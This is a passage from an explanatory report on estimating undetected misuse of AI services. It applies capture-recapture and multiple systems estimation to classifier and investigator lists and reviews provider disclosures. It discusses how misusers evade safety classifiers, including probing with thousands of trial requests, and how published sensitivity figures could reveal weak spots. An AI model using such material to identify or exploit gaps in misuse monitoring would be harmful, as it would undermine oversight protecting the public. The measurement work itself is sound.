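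The same reasoning works for any two lists of people. Write n1 and n2 for the lengths of the lists, m for the number of people on both, and N for the size of the whole population. If the lists are independent, the share of the n2 people who also appear on the other list, m / n2, should be close to the share of the whole population on that list, n1 / N. Solving for N gives

N = n1 × n2 / m

A large overlap suggests that the lists cover most of the population, and a small one suggests that many people are missing from both.

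### Classifiers and investigators as two catches

In the invented service, the provider has confirmed 1,320 of the 2,000 misuse accounts through its classifiers. If its investigators find 150 misuse accounts, 99 of which are among the 1,320, the estimated total is 1,320 × 150 / 99 = 2,000, which is correct. The two lists together contain 1,371 accounts, so 629 are on neither.

The calculation is closely related to the earlier corrections because it uses the investigators' cases as a test set for the classifiers. The classifiers caught 99 of these 150 cases, or 66%, and dividing 1,320 by 0.66 also gives 2,000. This test set has the advantage of containing real misusers, but the estimate is less reliable if the investigators' cases are less typical.

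The estimate depends on four conditions. The first is that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a misuser's chance of being on the other. The second is that every misuser has the same chance of appearing on a given list. The classifiers fail this second condition, since they catch 90% of ordinary misusers and 10% of adaptive ones. The estimate is still correct because, with two lists, only one has to meet this condition, and the investigators in this example are equally likely to find either kind of misuser.

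The population also has to be closed, meaning that nobody joins or leaves while the provider compiles the lists. This condition is hard for AI providers to meet because they ban the misusers they catch, whereas biologists release the fish they mark. If investigators look only at active accounts, they will miss anyone already banned because of the classifiers, which shrinks the overlap and makes the estimate too high. To avoid this, they would have to search stored records that include banned accounts.

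Finally, the provider has to match the lists correctly. If it fails to recognise 20 of the 99 shared cases, the estimate rises to 2,506. False matches make the estimate too low. Matching is easy when both lists record account numbers, but to estimate the number of actors, the provider must also link accounts that belong to the same actor.

### When the overlap is misleading

The same two lists can produce very different totals, depending on how the investigators choose their cases.

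| How investigators choose | Accounts on both lists | Share of their cases that the classifiers caught | Estimated misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly among all misusers | 99 | 66% | 2,000 |
| Mostly by following flags | 135 | 90% | 1,467 |
| Mostly among adaptive misusers | 39 | 26% | 5,077 |

When investigators follow flags, they tend to find accounts the classifiers have already caught. In the extreme case, where every investigation concerns a flagged account, the overlap is 150 and the estimate is 1,320, so the provider would conclude that its classifiers had missed nobody.

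A record of how each investigation began would help, because the analyst could then use only the accounts that investigators found without a flag. Suppose flags led investigators to 106 of the 150 accounts and unrelated leads led them to the other 44, of which the classifiers had caught 29. Using only those 44 gives an estimated total of 1,320 × 44 / 29, or about 2,003. The analyst would also have to leave out accounts that investigators found by searching for links to a flagged account, because those depend on the flag too.

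An overlap of 135 could also arise without any flags leading to investigations, if the investigators found only ordinary misusers and the classifiers also caught 90% of them. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, show that a two-list estimate tends to be too low when the same people are likely to be missing from both lists. In one of their examples, each list contains about 11% of the population on average, but some people are much easier to find than others, so the estimate is five-ninths of the true total.

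In the bottom row of the table, the estimate is two and a half times too high because the classifiers mostly find ordinary misusers and the investigators mostly find adaptive ones, which leaves few accounts on both lists. Capture-recapture estimates are therefore not always minimums.

The lists also become less independent when a provider uses its investigations to improve its classifiers, as Anthropic does. If the invented provider did the same and re-scanned its old traffic, its classifiers might catch the 51 accounts that only the investigators found. The classifiers' list would grow to 1,371 and include all 150 investigated accounts, so the estimate would fall from 2,000 to 1,371. To avoid this, the provider should compare the lists as they stood before either team used the other's findings.

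### Separating ordinary and adaptive misusers

Separating ordinary misusers from adaptive ones, as with the planted accounts, corrects the estimate of 5,077. Of the 150 accounts the investigators found, 30 are ordinary and 120 are adaptive.

| | On the classifiers' list | On the investigators' list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,260 | 30 | 27 | 1,260 × 30 / 27 = 1,400 |
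| Adaptive | 60 | 120 | 12 | 60 × 120 / 12 = 600 |

The total is again 2,000. The split works because the investigators' preference for adaptive misusers doesn't affect the estimate when the analyst compares adaptive misusers only with each other.

To make the split, the analyst needs to know which kind of misuser holds each account on either list, including the 1,281 accounts that only the classifiers caught. Investigators study accounts in depth and may notice attempts at evasion that a reviewer would miss. Suppose everyone labels the investigated accounts correctly, but reviewers recognise only half of the 48 adaptive accounts that the investigators never examined. The classifiers' list then seems to contain 36 adaptive accounts and 1,284 ordinary ones. The estimates become 360 adaptive accounts and 1,427 ordinary ones, for a total of 1,787.

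The analyst needs evidence from before each user was caught that shows how they behaved towards the classifiers. Sorting accounts by how skilled their owners seem would be a poor substitute. Anthropic writes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind a cyber operation, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that used to take a skilled team.

Even with perfect labels, the estimate of 600 rests on only 12 shared accounts. By chance, the overlap could easily have been 8 or 16, which would give estimates of 900 or 450. With no overlap, the formula would divide by zero. Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker (2025), in *Bias Correction in Multiple Systems Estimation*, warn that estimates from small samples can be substantially biased. For two lists, they point to a correction by Douglas Chapman, which adds one to each list's size and to the overlap, then subtracts one from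 the result. It lowers the adaptive estimate from 600 to 567, but the earlier estimate only from 2,000 to 1,994.

Misusers within each group may also differ. Some of the 600 adaptive misusers might evade both the classifiers and the investigators far better than others, and the analyst can't divide them further without knowing what distinguishes them.

### Misusers who appear on no list

A third list can reveal a problem with the first two. In the example where investigators mostly follow flags, the overlap of 135 gives an estimate of 1,467. Suppose outside organisations report 100 accounts, drawn evenly from all misuse accounts, and the classifiers had caught 66 of them. Comparing the classifiers' list with the outside reports gives 1,320 × 100 / 66 = 2,000. The two estimates differ, so at least one pair of lists isn't independent. An analyst who knows that investigators often follow flags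 would put more trust in the estimate of 2,000.

With three lists, a misuser can be in any of eight combinations, from all three lists to none. The provider can count the misusers in seven of these but has to estimate how many are on no list. Extending capture-recapture to more than two lists is called multiple systems estimation. It doesn't require every pair of lists to be independent, because the analyst can use the people on the third list to estimate how strongly the other two depend on each other.

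Even with three lists, the estimate depends on an assumption about people who appear on none of them. The usual model assumes that flags and investigations are as strongly related among accounts that outsiders reported as among accounts they did not. This could easily be false, because outsiders may mainly report large, public operations, and investigators may be much more likely to follow up a flag on one of those.

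The lists also cannot reveal people whom no method can find. If the service had another 500 misusers who disguised their purpose so well that neither the classifiers, the investigators nor any outsider detected them, the true total would be 2,500. The three lists and their overlaps would not change, so the estimate would still be 2,000. Binette and Steorts prove that every such estimate needs an assumption connecting the people on no list to those on at least one. The observed data provide no information about whether the assumption is true.

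A lower-bound estimator makes a weaker claim. The best known, by the statistician Anne Chao, can work with a single list that records how often each person was seen. If f1 people were seen exactly once and f2 exactly twice, the estimated minimum number never seen is

f1² / (2 × f2)

*Some ideas on teaching capture-recapture techniques in epidemiology and the social sciences* describes a similar use of repeat counts for drug users, some of whom contact a service many times and others never.

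In the invented service, suppose the classifiers flag 379 of the 1,320 misusers exactly once, 374 exactly twice and the rest more often. The formula gives at least 192 unseen misusers, for a minimum total of 1,512. That minimum is correct but not very informative, since the service actually has 2,000 misusers. Most of the repeat flags belong to ordinary misusers, whose flags reveal little about people the classifiers almost never catch.

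The provider would have to count flags before acting on them, because a ban prevents further flags. The flags would also have to be independent of each other. If misusers became more careful after a first warning, fewer of them would have exactly two flags, and the supposed minimum could exceed the true total.

### Counting victims of modern slavery in the UK

Researchers have used these methods to count other hidden populations, including victims of forced labour, human trafficking and other forms of modern slavery. *Modern slavery in the UK* (Bales, Hesketh and Silverman, 2015) started with 2,744 potential victims known to the authorities in 2013. More than 100 organisations had supplied the records, which the researchers grouped into six lists. About 91% of these potential victims appeared on only one list.

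The published counts show how badly a two-list estimate can go wrong. Applying the simple formula to four pairs of lists, with the National Crime Agency's cases included under the police, gives these totals:

| Pair of lists | People on each list | People on both | Estimated victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local authorities and charities | 94 and 567 | 18 | 2,961 |
| Police and charities | 1,169 and 567 | 68 | 9,747 |
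| Police and other government bodies | 1,169 and 807 | 81 | 11,647 |
| General public and charities | 336 and 567 | 1 | 190,512 |

Bales and colleagues suggest that local authorities and charities refer victims to each other, which would increase the overlap and make the 2,961 too low. Reports from the public often lacked the details found in official referrals, so some matches may have been missed. A provider would have similar problems when its flags lead to investigations and when outside tips don't identify an account.

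The researchers fitted a model with a term for each list and others for pairs of lists that overlapped more or less than they would if they were independent. They estimated 10,000 to 13,000 victims and concluded that the authorities knew of roughly 20% to 30% of them. They called the result tentative because the model's assumptions were hard to verify.

Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, objected first to how the original analysis chose which pairs to include. It used the data to select the pairs, then calculated its interval as if they had been fixed in advance. When Whitehead and colleagues applied the same procedure to 10,000 simulated data sets with a known answer, its 95% intervals contained that answer only 39.1% of the time. Including every pair raised this to 94.4%, but with the real data it widened the interval to roughly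 6,200 to 20,800 victims.

The critics' other objection concerned the assumption about people on no list. When they allowed for more complicated relationships among three lists and used another standard way of choosing the model's terms, they estimated 5,552 victims, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485 that doesn't overlap with the original one. They claimed only that the data were not enough to determine which model to use, not that 5,552 was right.

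*Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020) defended the method. According to *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2020), Vincent and colleagues wanted the simulations to leave out the pairs that the original analysis had found unimportant. Whitehead and colleagues replied that a sound method should work whether or not those pairs matter.

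They did acknowledge progress on the intervals. Silverman and others had developed a way to include the choice of terms in the uncertainty, which gave an interval of 9,300 to 14,300. In one simulated example, such intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. This answers much of the objection about selection, but it doesn't help with the assumption about people on no list.

Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, cautioned that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers. In March 2020, the UK's Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the exercise, citing changes in the data sources and problems with the model. Silverman (2020), in *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK*, agreed that a repeat would probably not allow a meaningful comparison. The original estimate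 had supported a new law against modern slavery, and that success had probably changed how victims appeared in the records.

Binette and Steorts tested the method against known totals. They treated one list as the whole population and estimated its length from the people on it who also appeared on other lists. For example, local authorities in the UK had recorded 94 victims, but the researchers gave the model only the 40 who also appeared elsewhere. Across several countries' data, the median estimate was about 14% to 39% too low, depending on the method. These results are encouraging, but the test can't include anyone who was on no list. In a separate calculation with three-quarters of the population unseen, fairly modest differences in how easy people were to find reduced estimates to about half the true total, and using more than three lists hardly helped.

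Multiple systems estimation is still disputed. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) recommends using it again, every three years, as the most cost-efficient and least biased method for the UK as a whole. The review comes from the Rights Lab at the University of Nottingham, where Silverman worked when he published his 2019 reanalysis, so it is not fully independent.

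The review says the Home Office would first have to change how it stores referrals. Its system merges several referrals of the same person into one record, which destroys the evidence of overlap. An AI provider would lose the same evidence if it merged a flag and an outside tip into one case without recording both sources.

### Why investigations correct the count only partly

Investigators' lists rarely sample misusers evenly. Analysts have limited time and tend to spend it on cases that look serious, such as espionage or weapons work. If those misusers hide better than average, the overlap between the two lists is too small and the estimate is too high. If large operations also set off more flags, that pushes the estimate too low. The provider can't tell from the overlap alone which error is larger.

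Analysts also need a lead, which often comes from a mistake. One criminal in Anthropic's report exposed the address of a server and several access codes for automated Telegram accounts. More careful people may leave no trace. Whitehead and colleagues raise the same concern about human traffickers, since several agencies may detect the careless ones while none detects the competent ones. Both lists then miss the same people, and the estimate is too low.

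Zero data retention can also distort the estimate. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 misusers have zero-retention accounts, and the classifiers catch 30% of them but 75% of the other 1,600. That makes 120 + 1,200 = 1,320 confirmed cases, as before. If the investigators can find only misusers whose content the provider stores, about three-quarters of their cases will also be on the classifiers' list. The estimate is then 1,320 / 0.75 = 1,760 instead of 2,000, because the provider has assumed that its classifiers work equally well on accounts the investigators couldn't examine.

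Outsiders have even less data, since companies publish only some of their cases. If the invented provider described ten of its 150 cases and mentioned that the classifiers had caught two of them, a reader might calculate 1,320 × 10 / 2 = 6,600 misusers. That figure would mostly depend on which cases the company considered interesting. Anthropic's report includes only one case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, a distillation campaign, so the published cases offer almost no basis for estimating those models separately.

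No provider or outside researcher seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate of AI misuse. Providers have the records to attempt one privately, but outsiders would need at least the lengths of both lists, their overlap, and an account of how the investigators found their cases. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks with a large collection of incidents, and uses human-labelled records to measure its classifier's errors, which is closer to the Rogan-Gladen correction than to capture-recapture. It had no measurements of the classifier's accuracy on one group, AI-harm incidents, so its model began by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

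## Reporting a misuse rate and judging one that is published

The invented service now has three totals for the same month: 1,320 confirmed misuse accounts, 1,467 after correcting for the tested sensitivity, and 2,000 from the two-list estimate. The arithmetic is correct in all three, but if the provider published one on its own, readers couldn't tell which kind of number it was or how far to trust it.

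### A model statement

Readers need to know the unit, the period, what the provider counts as misuse, which classifier was running and what traffic it covered. They also need the tested sensitivity and a description of the people it was tested on. For the invented service, all of this fits on half a page:

> In March, 1,000,000 accounts sent at least one request, and after appeals the company had confirmed misuse on 1,320 of them (0.132%). Misuse means fraud, malicious hacking, covert propaganda and the sexual exploitation of children, under the policy of 1 January. The count excludes bans for using the service from an unsupported country, and the figures do not cover another 40,000 accounts that have zero data retention. Version 4 of the classifiers ran on all 1,000,000 accounts for the whole month. In February, it flagged 90% of a test collection of misuse by people who made no effort to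 hide, but the company has no test result for people who do. There were at least 1,320 misuse accounts if reviewers mistook no legitimate account for misuse. There were about 1,467 (0.147%) if the classifiers catch 90% of all misusers, including those who try to hide. There were about 2,000 (0.2%) if the company's investigators were equally likely to find any misuser, flagged or not, because the classifiers had caught 99 of the 150 misuse accounts the investigators found. Chance alone could put this last estimate anywhere from about 1,800 to 2,200. Misuse that neither the classifiers nor the investigators can recognise would add to these figures.

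The range from 1,320 to 2,000 shows how the estimate changes with the assumption. It is not a confidence interval, and the true number could be higher than all three estimates.

The second and third figures also conflict. If the classifiers caught 90% of all misusers, they should have caught about 135 of the investigators' 150 accounts. They caught 99, which is far too few to be explained by chance. Either the classifiers catch much less than 90% overall, or the investigators mostly found people who hide well. Both explanations mean that some misusers are much harder to catch than the ones in the test, so 1,467 is probably too low. It is still worth printing, because many readers would otherwise calculate it themselves and accept it as the answer.

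The floor of 1,320 also assumes that every confirmed case is correct. If 5% were mistakes, the floor would be 1,254. It also applies only to accounts. A provider that can't link accounts doesn't know whether 1,320 accounts belong to 1,320 people or to 300.

When a provider changes its classifier, misuse counts from before and after the change aren't comparable unless it runs both versions on the same traffic for a while. Suppose the old version leads to 1,320 confirmed cases in March, and version 5 replaces it in April and leads to 1,400. The published count rises by 6%, but if version 5 would have found 1,450 cases in March, the like-for-like change is a fall of 3%. Publishing both March figures would let readers see this.

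### The 832 banned accounts

No provider seems to publish a statement like this, so readers have to judge figures that lack some of its parts. A good example is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the study mentioned earlier of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

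The period and the unit are clear, although the study calls the 832 accounts "actors" and one actor can hold several accounts. The text gives the shares for each half but not the number of accounts in each. The denominator contains only banned accounts with enough detail to study, so the figures describe the mix of people Anthropic caught and can't show what share of Claude's users are hackers.

Chance is unlikely to explain the rise. If the accounts were split evenly between the halves, the 95% interval for the difference of 22.6 percentage points would run from about 16 to 29. It is harder to determine why the two groups of accounts differ.

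Detection alone could produce the difference. In this invented example, the number of misusers at each risk level never changes:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk actors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of them detected | 40% | 30% |
| Low-risk actors detected | 400 | 300 |
| Higher-risk actors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of them detected | 20% | 38% |
| Higher-risk actors detected | 200 | 380 |
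| Higher-risk share of those detected | 33.3% | 55.9% |

If each actor had one account and 65% of the detected accounts had enough detail to study, the sample would contain 390 accounts from the first half and 442 from the second, or 832 in all.

The published data cannot rule out this example, but they are not evidence that detection changed in this way. A near doubling of sensitivity to higher-risk actors within a year would be a big improvement. Still, detection probably changed somewhat, because Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers after the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which fell in the middle of the study period. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection "may have contributed" to the rise. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary for a wider audience, reports the same rise without that caveat.

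The scoring could also have pushed the share up. An account gets up to 35 points for the threat the actor poses, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for impact. The impact points come from Anthropic's safety classifiers and investigators' assessments, so a change in either could change an account's score even if its owner's behavior stayed the same.

Guru and colleagues add the three parts instead of multiplying them, because a multiplied score would be zero whenever one part was missing. Their example is someone who builds working malware but has no known victim. Adding is sensible for deciding which cases deserve attention. But the same malware author would probably score higher if investigators had time to find a victim, so more thorough investigations could raise scores even if attackers behaved no differently.

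The scores may not have shifted much. If they roughly follow a bell curve, the share above a fixed line would go from 33.5% to 56.1% if the average rose by about 0.6 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a guess, the average would have risen by about 6 points out of 100.

Linking accounts held by the same group could also change the share. If one group held 100 of the higher-risk accounts in the second half of the example, counting that group once would cut the share from 56% to 43%.

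There is some evidence that attackers' behaviour really changed. Guru and colleagues found that use of Claude for account discovery (looking for valid accounts inside a network the attacker has already entered) rose by 8.9%, while use for phishing fell by 8.6%. This fits their view that attackers increasingly use AI in the later stages of a break-in. But the evidence comes from the same 832 accounts, and account discovery would also become more common in that sample if Anthropic got better at catching attackers who are already inside networks.

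A rising share alone does not support the study's claim that the number of higher-risk actors is growing. If Anthropic had caught 200 higher-risk actors in each half while low-risk cases fell from 400 to 157, the higher-risk share would also have risen from 33% to 56%.

The activity of 84.4% of the accounts included "defense evasion", a category from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. The term refers to getting past the victim's security software, so the figure doesn't mean that 84.4% of the misusers tried to evade Anthropic's classifiers.

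Anthropic could largely settle whether its detection or the misusers changed by running one fixed version of its detection and scoring over stored traffic from both halves. If only detection changed, as in the table, the higher-risk share would be near 56% in both halves. If only the misusers changed, the shares would again be about 33% and 56%. The test would miss conversations Anthropic no longer has.

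It would also help to know how many accounts there were before and after the selection for detail, and how Anthropic found each one. If the higher-risk share also rose among accounts found only through outside tips, changes in the classifiers would be a less likely cause of the increase.

A repeat of the study next year would be harder to interpret because Anthropic has used the results to update its classifiers so that they catch the techniques with high risk scores. If the update works, the higher-risk share of banned accounts will rise again, whatever attackers do.

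### When the rate falls

A falling rate is tempting to report as good news, but at least four different causes can produce one.

| Cause | True rate on this service | Trace it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Less misuse | Falls | The classifiers catch planted accounts as often as before, audits of unflagged accounts find fewer cases, and outside tips become rarer |
| Better evasion | Stays the same or rises | Recall on an old test set holds up, but planted accounts that imitate current evasion get through more often, and more tips lead to accounts with no flag |
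| A higher flagging threshold | Stays the same | The fall begins on the day of the change, false alarms drop as well, and re-scoring the traffic at the old threshold brings the cases back |
| Misusers move to other services | Falls | The provider's own records look much as they would with less misuse, but other companies find the same actors |

A change in the threshold is the easiest cause to check, because the provider made it and should have a record of it. It is hardest to tell from one company's data whether misuse has fallen or moved elsewhere, though the data occasionally contains evidence of a move. In the chikungunya case, the developer used Claude to write the code that sent sensitive prompts to other models, so the evidence was in Claude's own traffic.

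Several causes can operate at once. The same platform's operator moved some misuse off Claude, but also returned after the bans and brought some back.

With repeated planted tests, a provider can estimate how much each cause contributed to a change in the count. In the invented service, confirmed cases fell from 1,320 to 840. If realistic planted tests put the sensitivity at 66% in the first month and 50% in the second, the estimated number of misusers fell by 16%, from 2,000 to 1,680. Weaker detection accounts for the rest of the 36% drop in confirmed cases. But if each test used 200 planted accounts, uncertainty in the sensitivities alone would leave a range from a fall of about 29% to almost no change. A provider would need larger tests to support a claim that misuse fell modestly.

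The number of accounts Anthropic banned, for example, fell by 37% between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Anthropic overturned 1,500 bans on appeal in the first period and 1,000 in the second, about 0.14% of bans each time. A higher threshold would probably have reduced mistaken bans faster than correct ones, so the steady share of overturned bans is weak evidence against that explanation. The appeals data doesn't help distinguish between the other three explanations.

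Rising counts need the same care. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of suspected child abuse material in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second, about eight times as many. The earlier edition of its hub mentions only hash-matching, while the later one also mentions classifiers, so part of the rise could come from a change in detection methods.

That part may be small. In the first half of 2026, the classifier for new material produced about 13% of the reports. At that share, it would account for only about 670 of the 5,005. More users, more uploads or a larger database of known images could explain the rest.

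Checking whether a published breakdown adds up to the stated total is also useful. The three categories Anthropic lists for the first half of 2026 come to 254 fewer reports than the total, and the hub gives no explanation for the difference. A gap of under 2% hardly matters here, but a larger one could mean that some cases have no category or that the categories use different units.

### What providers have to report

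The main laws that apply to AI providers in 2026 require them to report on moderation or serious incidents. None seems to require them to estimate how much misuse they missed.

The closest requirement is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which obliges online services to publish regular reports on how they moderate content, including indicators of the accuracy of automated tools and their possible rate of error. A provider could calculate that error rate from decisions it later reversed, which would count false alarms but leave out misses, so the rate would not measure sensitivity.

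The reports also cover only part of a chatbot service. Anthropic publishes them for certain features of Claude.ai. Its first report covered May to December 2025, while its hub counts bans from July to December. The reports also include enforcement against web addresses, and Anthropic's outside search provider carries out some of that enforcement. Blocked addresses are another separate unit, so they don't belong in a count of accounts.

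The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to do so. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, has a similar rule for critical safety incidents. Both laws cover severe harm or danger, such as deaths. The fake bank message from the first example would fall far below that level, and so would a million such messages if each were an isolated attempt.

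American law requires providers to report child abuse material they become aware of, but it doesn't require them to search for it. A provider that searches harder will therefore file more reports than one that doesn't, even if their users behave identically.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic gave investors a previously unpublished estimate that rule-breaking customers brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, so the estimate amounts to about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. According to Mint, these customers probably include other AI labs that trained their models on Claude's answers.

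Compared with the model statement, the figure has a unit and a period but lacks a narrow definition of misuse and any estimate of the customers Anthropic missed. If Anthropic gets better at identifying rule-breakers, the percentage could rise while misuse stays the same. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is also preliminary and may still change. But companies can be sued over false statements in such filings, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to be careful with the number.

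### Whether to publish sensitivity figures

A count of detected misuse is hard to interpret without the classifiers' sensitivity, the share of misuse they catch, but publishing that sensitivity can help misusers. If a provider announced that its classifiers catch 95% of misuse in one field and 60% in another, it would show misusers where they are more likely to succeed. A breakdown by type of disguise would be worse, because it would show which disguises work best. Publishing a sensitivity could also make it inaccurate, because misusers would move towards whatever the classifiers miss.

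A single overall figure reveals much less. Someone who reads only that the invented service catches 66% of misuse accounts learns that about a third escape, but not how they do it. Determined misusers also find weaknesses without published figures, as the lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 trial requests did. OpenAI has already published separate recall figures for biology and cybersecurity, apparently judging that the benefit was worth the risk.

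Providers make similar choices about their case studies. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, Anthropic included snippets of malicious code and prompts in its September 2026 report and urged governments and competitors to look for similar abuse. But Singh (2026) notes in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* that Anthropic withheld the specific biological techniques and the names of institutions and countries. A provider could report its classifiers' sensitivity in the same way, with more detail for scams than for weapons.

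The provider could also wait to publish version 4's sensitivity until version 5 has replaced it. By then the figure is less useful to a misuser but still lets readers correct the old counts. The delay would have to be long enough for the provider to fix the old weaknesses, and some of them may survive several versions. For those, the provider could give the details to a regulator or an outside tester and publish only the overall range.

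The stronger reason for not publishing may be commercial. A provider that tests its classifiers against skilled evasion and reports catching 40% of misuse will look worse than a competitor that tests on easy cases and reports 95%, even if its classifiers are better. Each company therefore has a reason to choose an easy test or publish nothing. An outside body that ran the same tests on every provider would reduce this incentive, but it would need the kind of access that the UK's AI Security Institute had to GPT-5.6's monitor.
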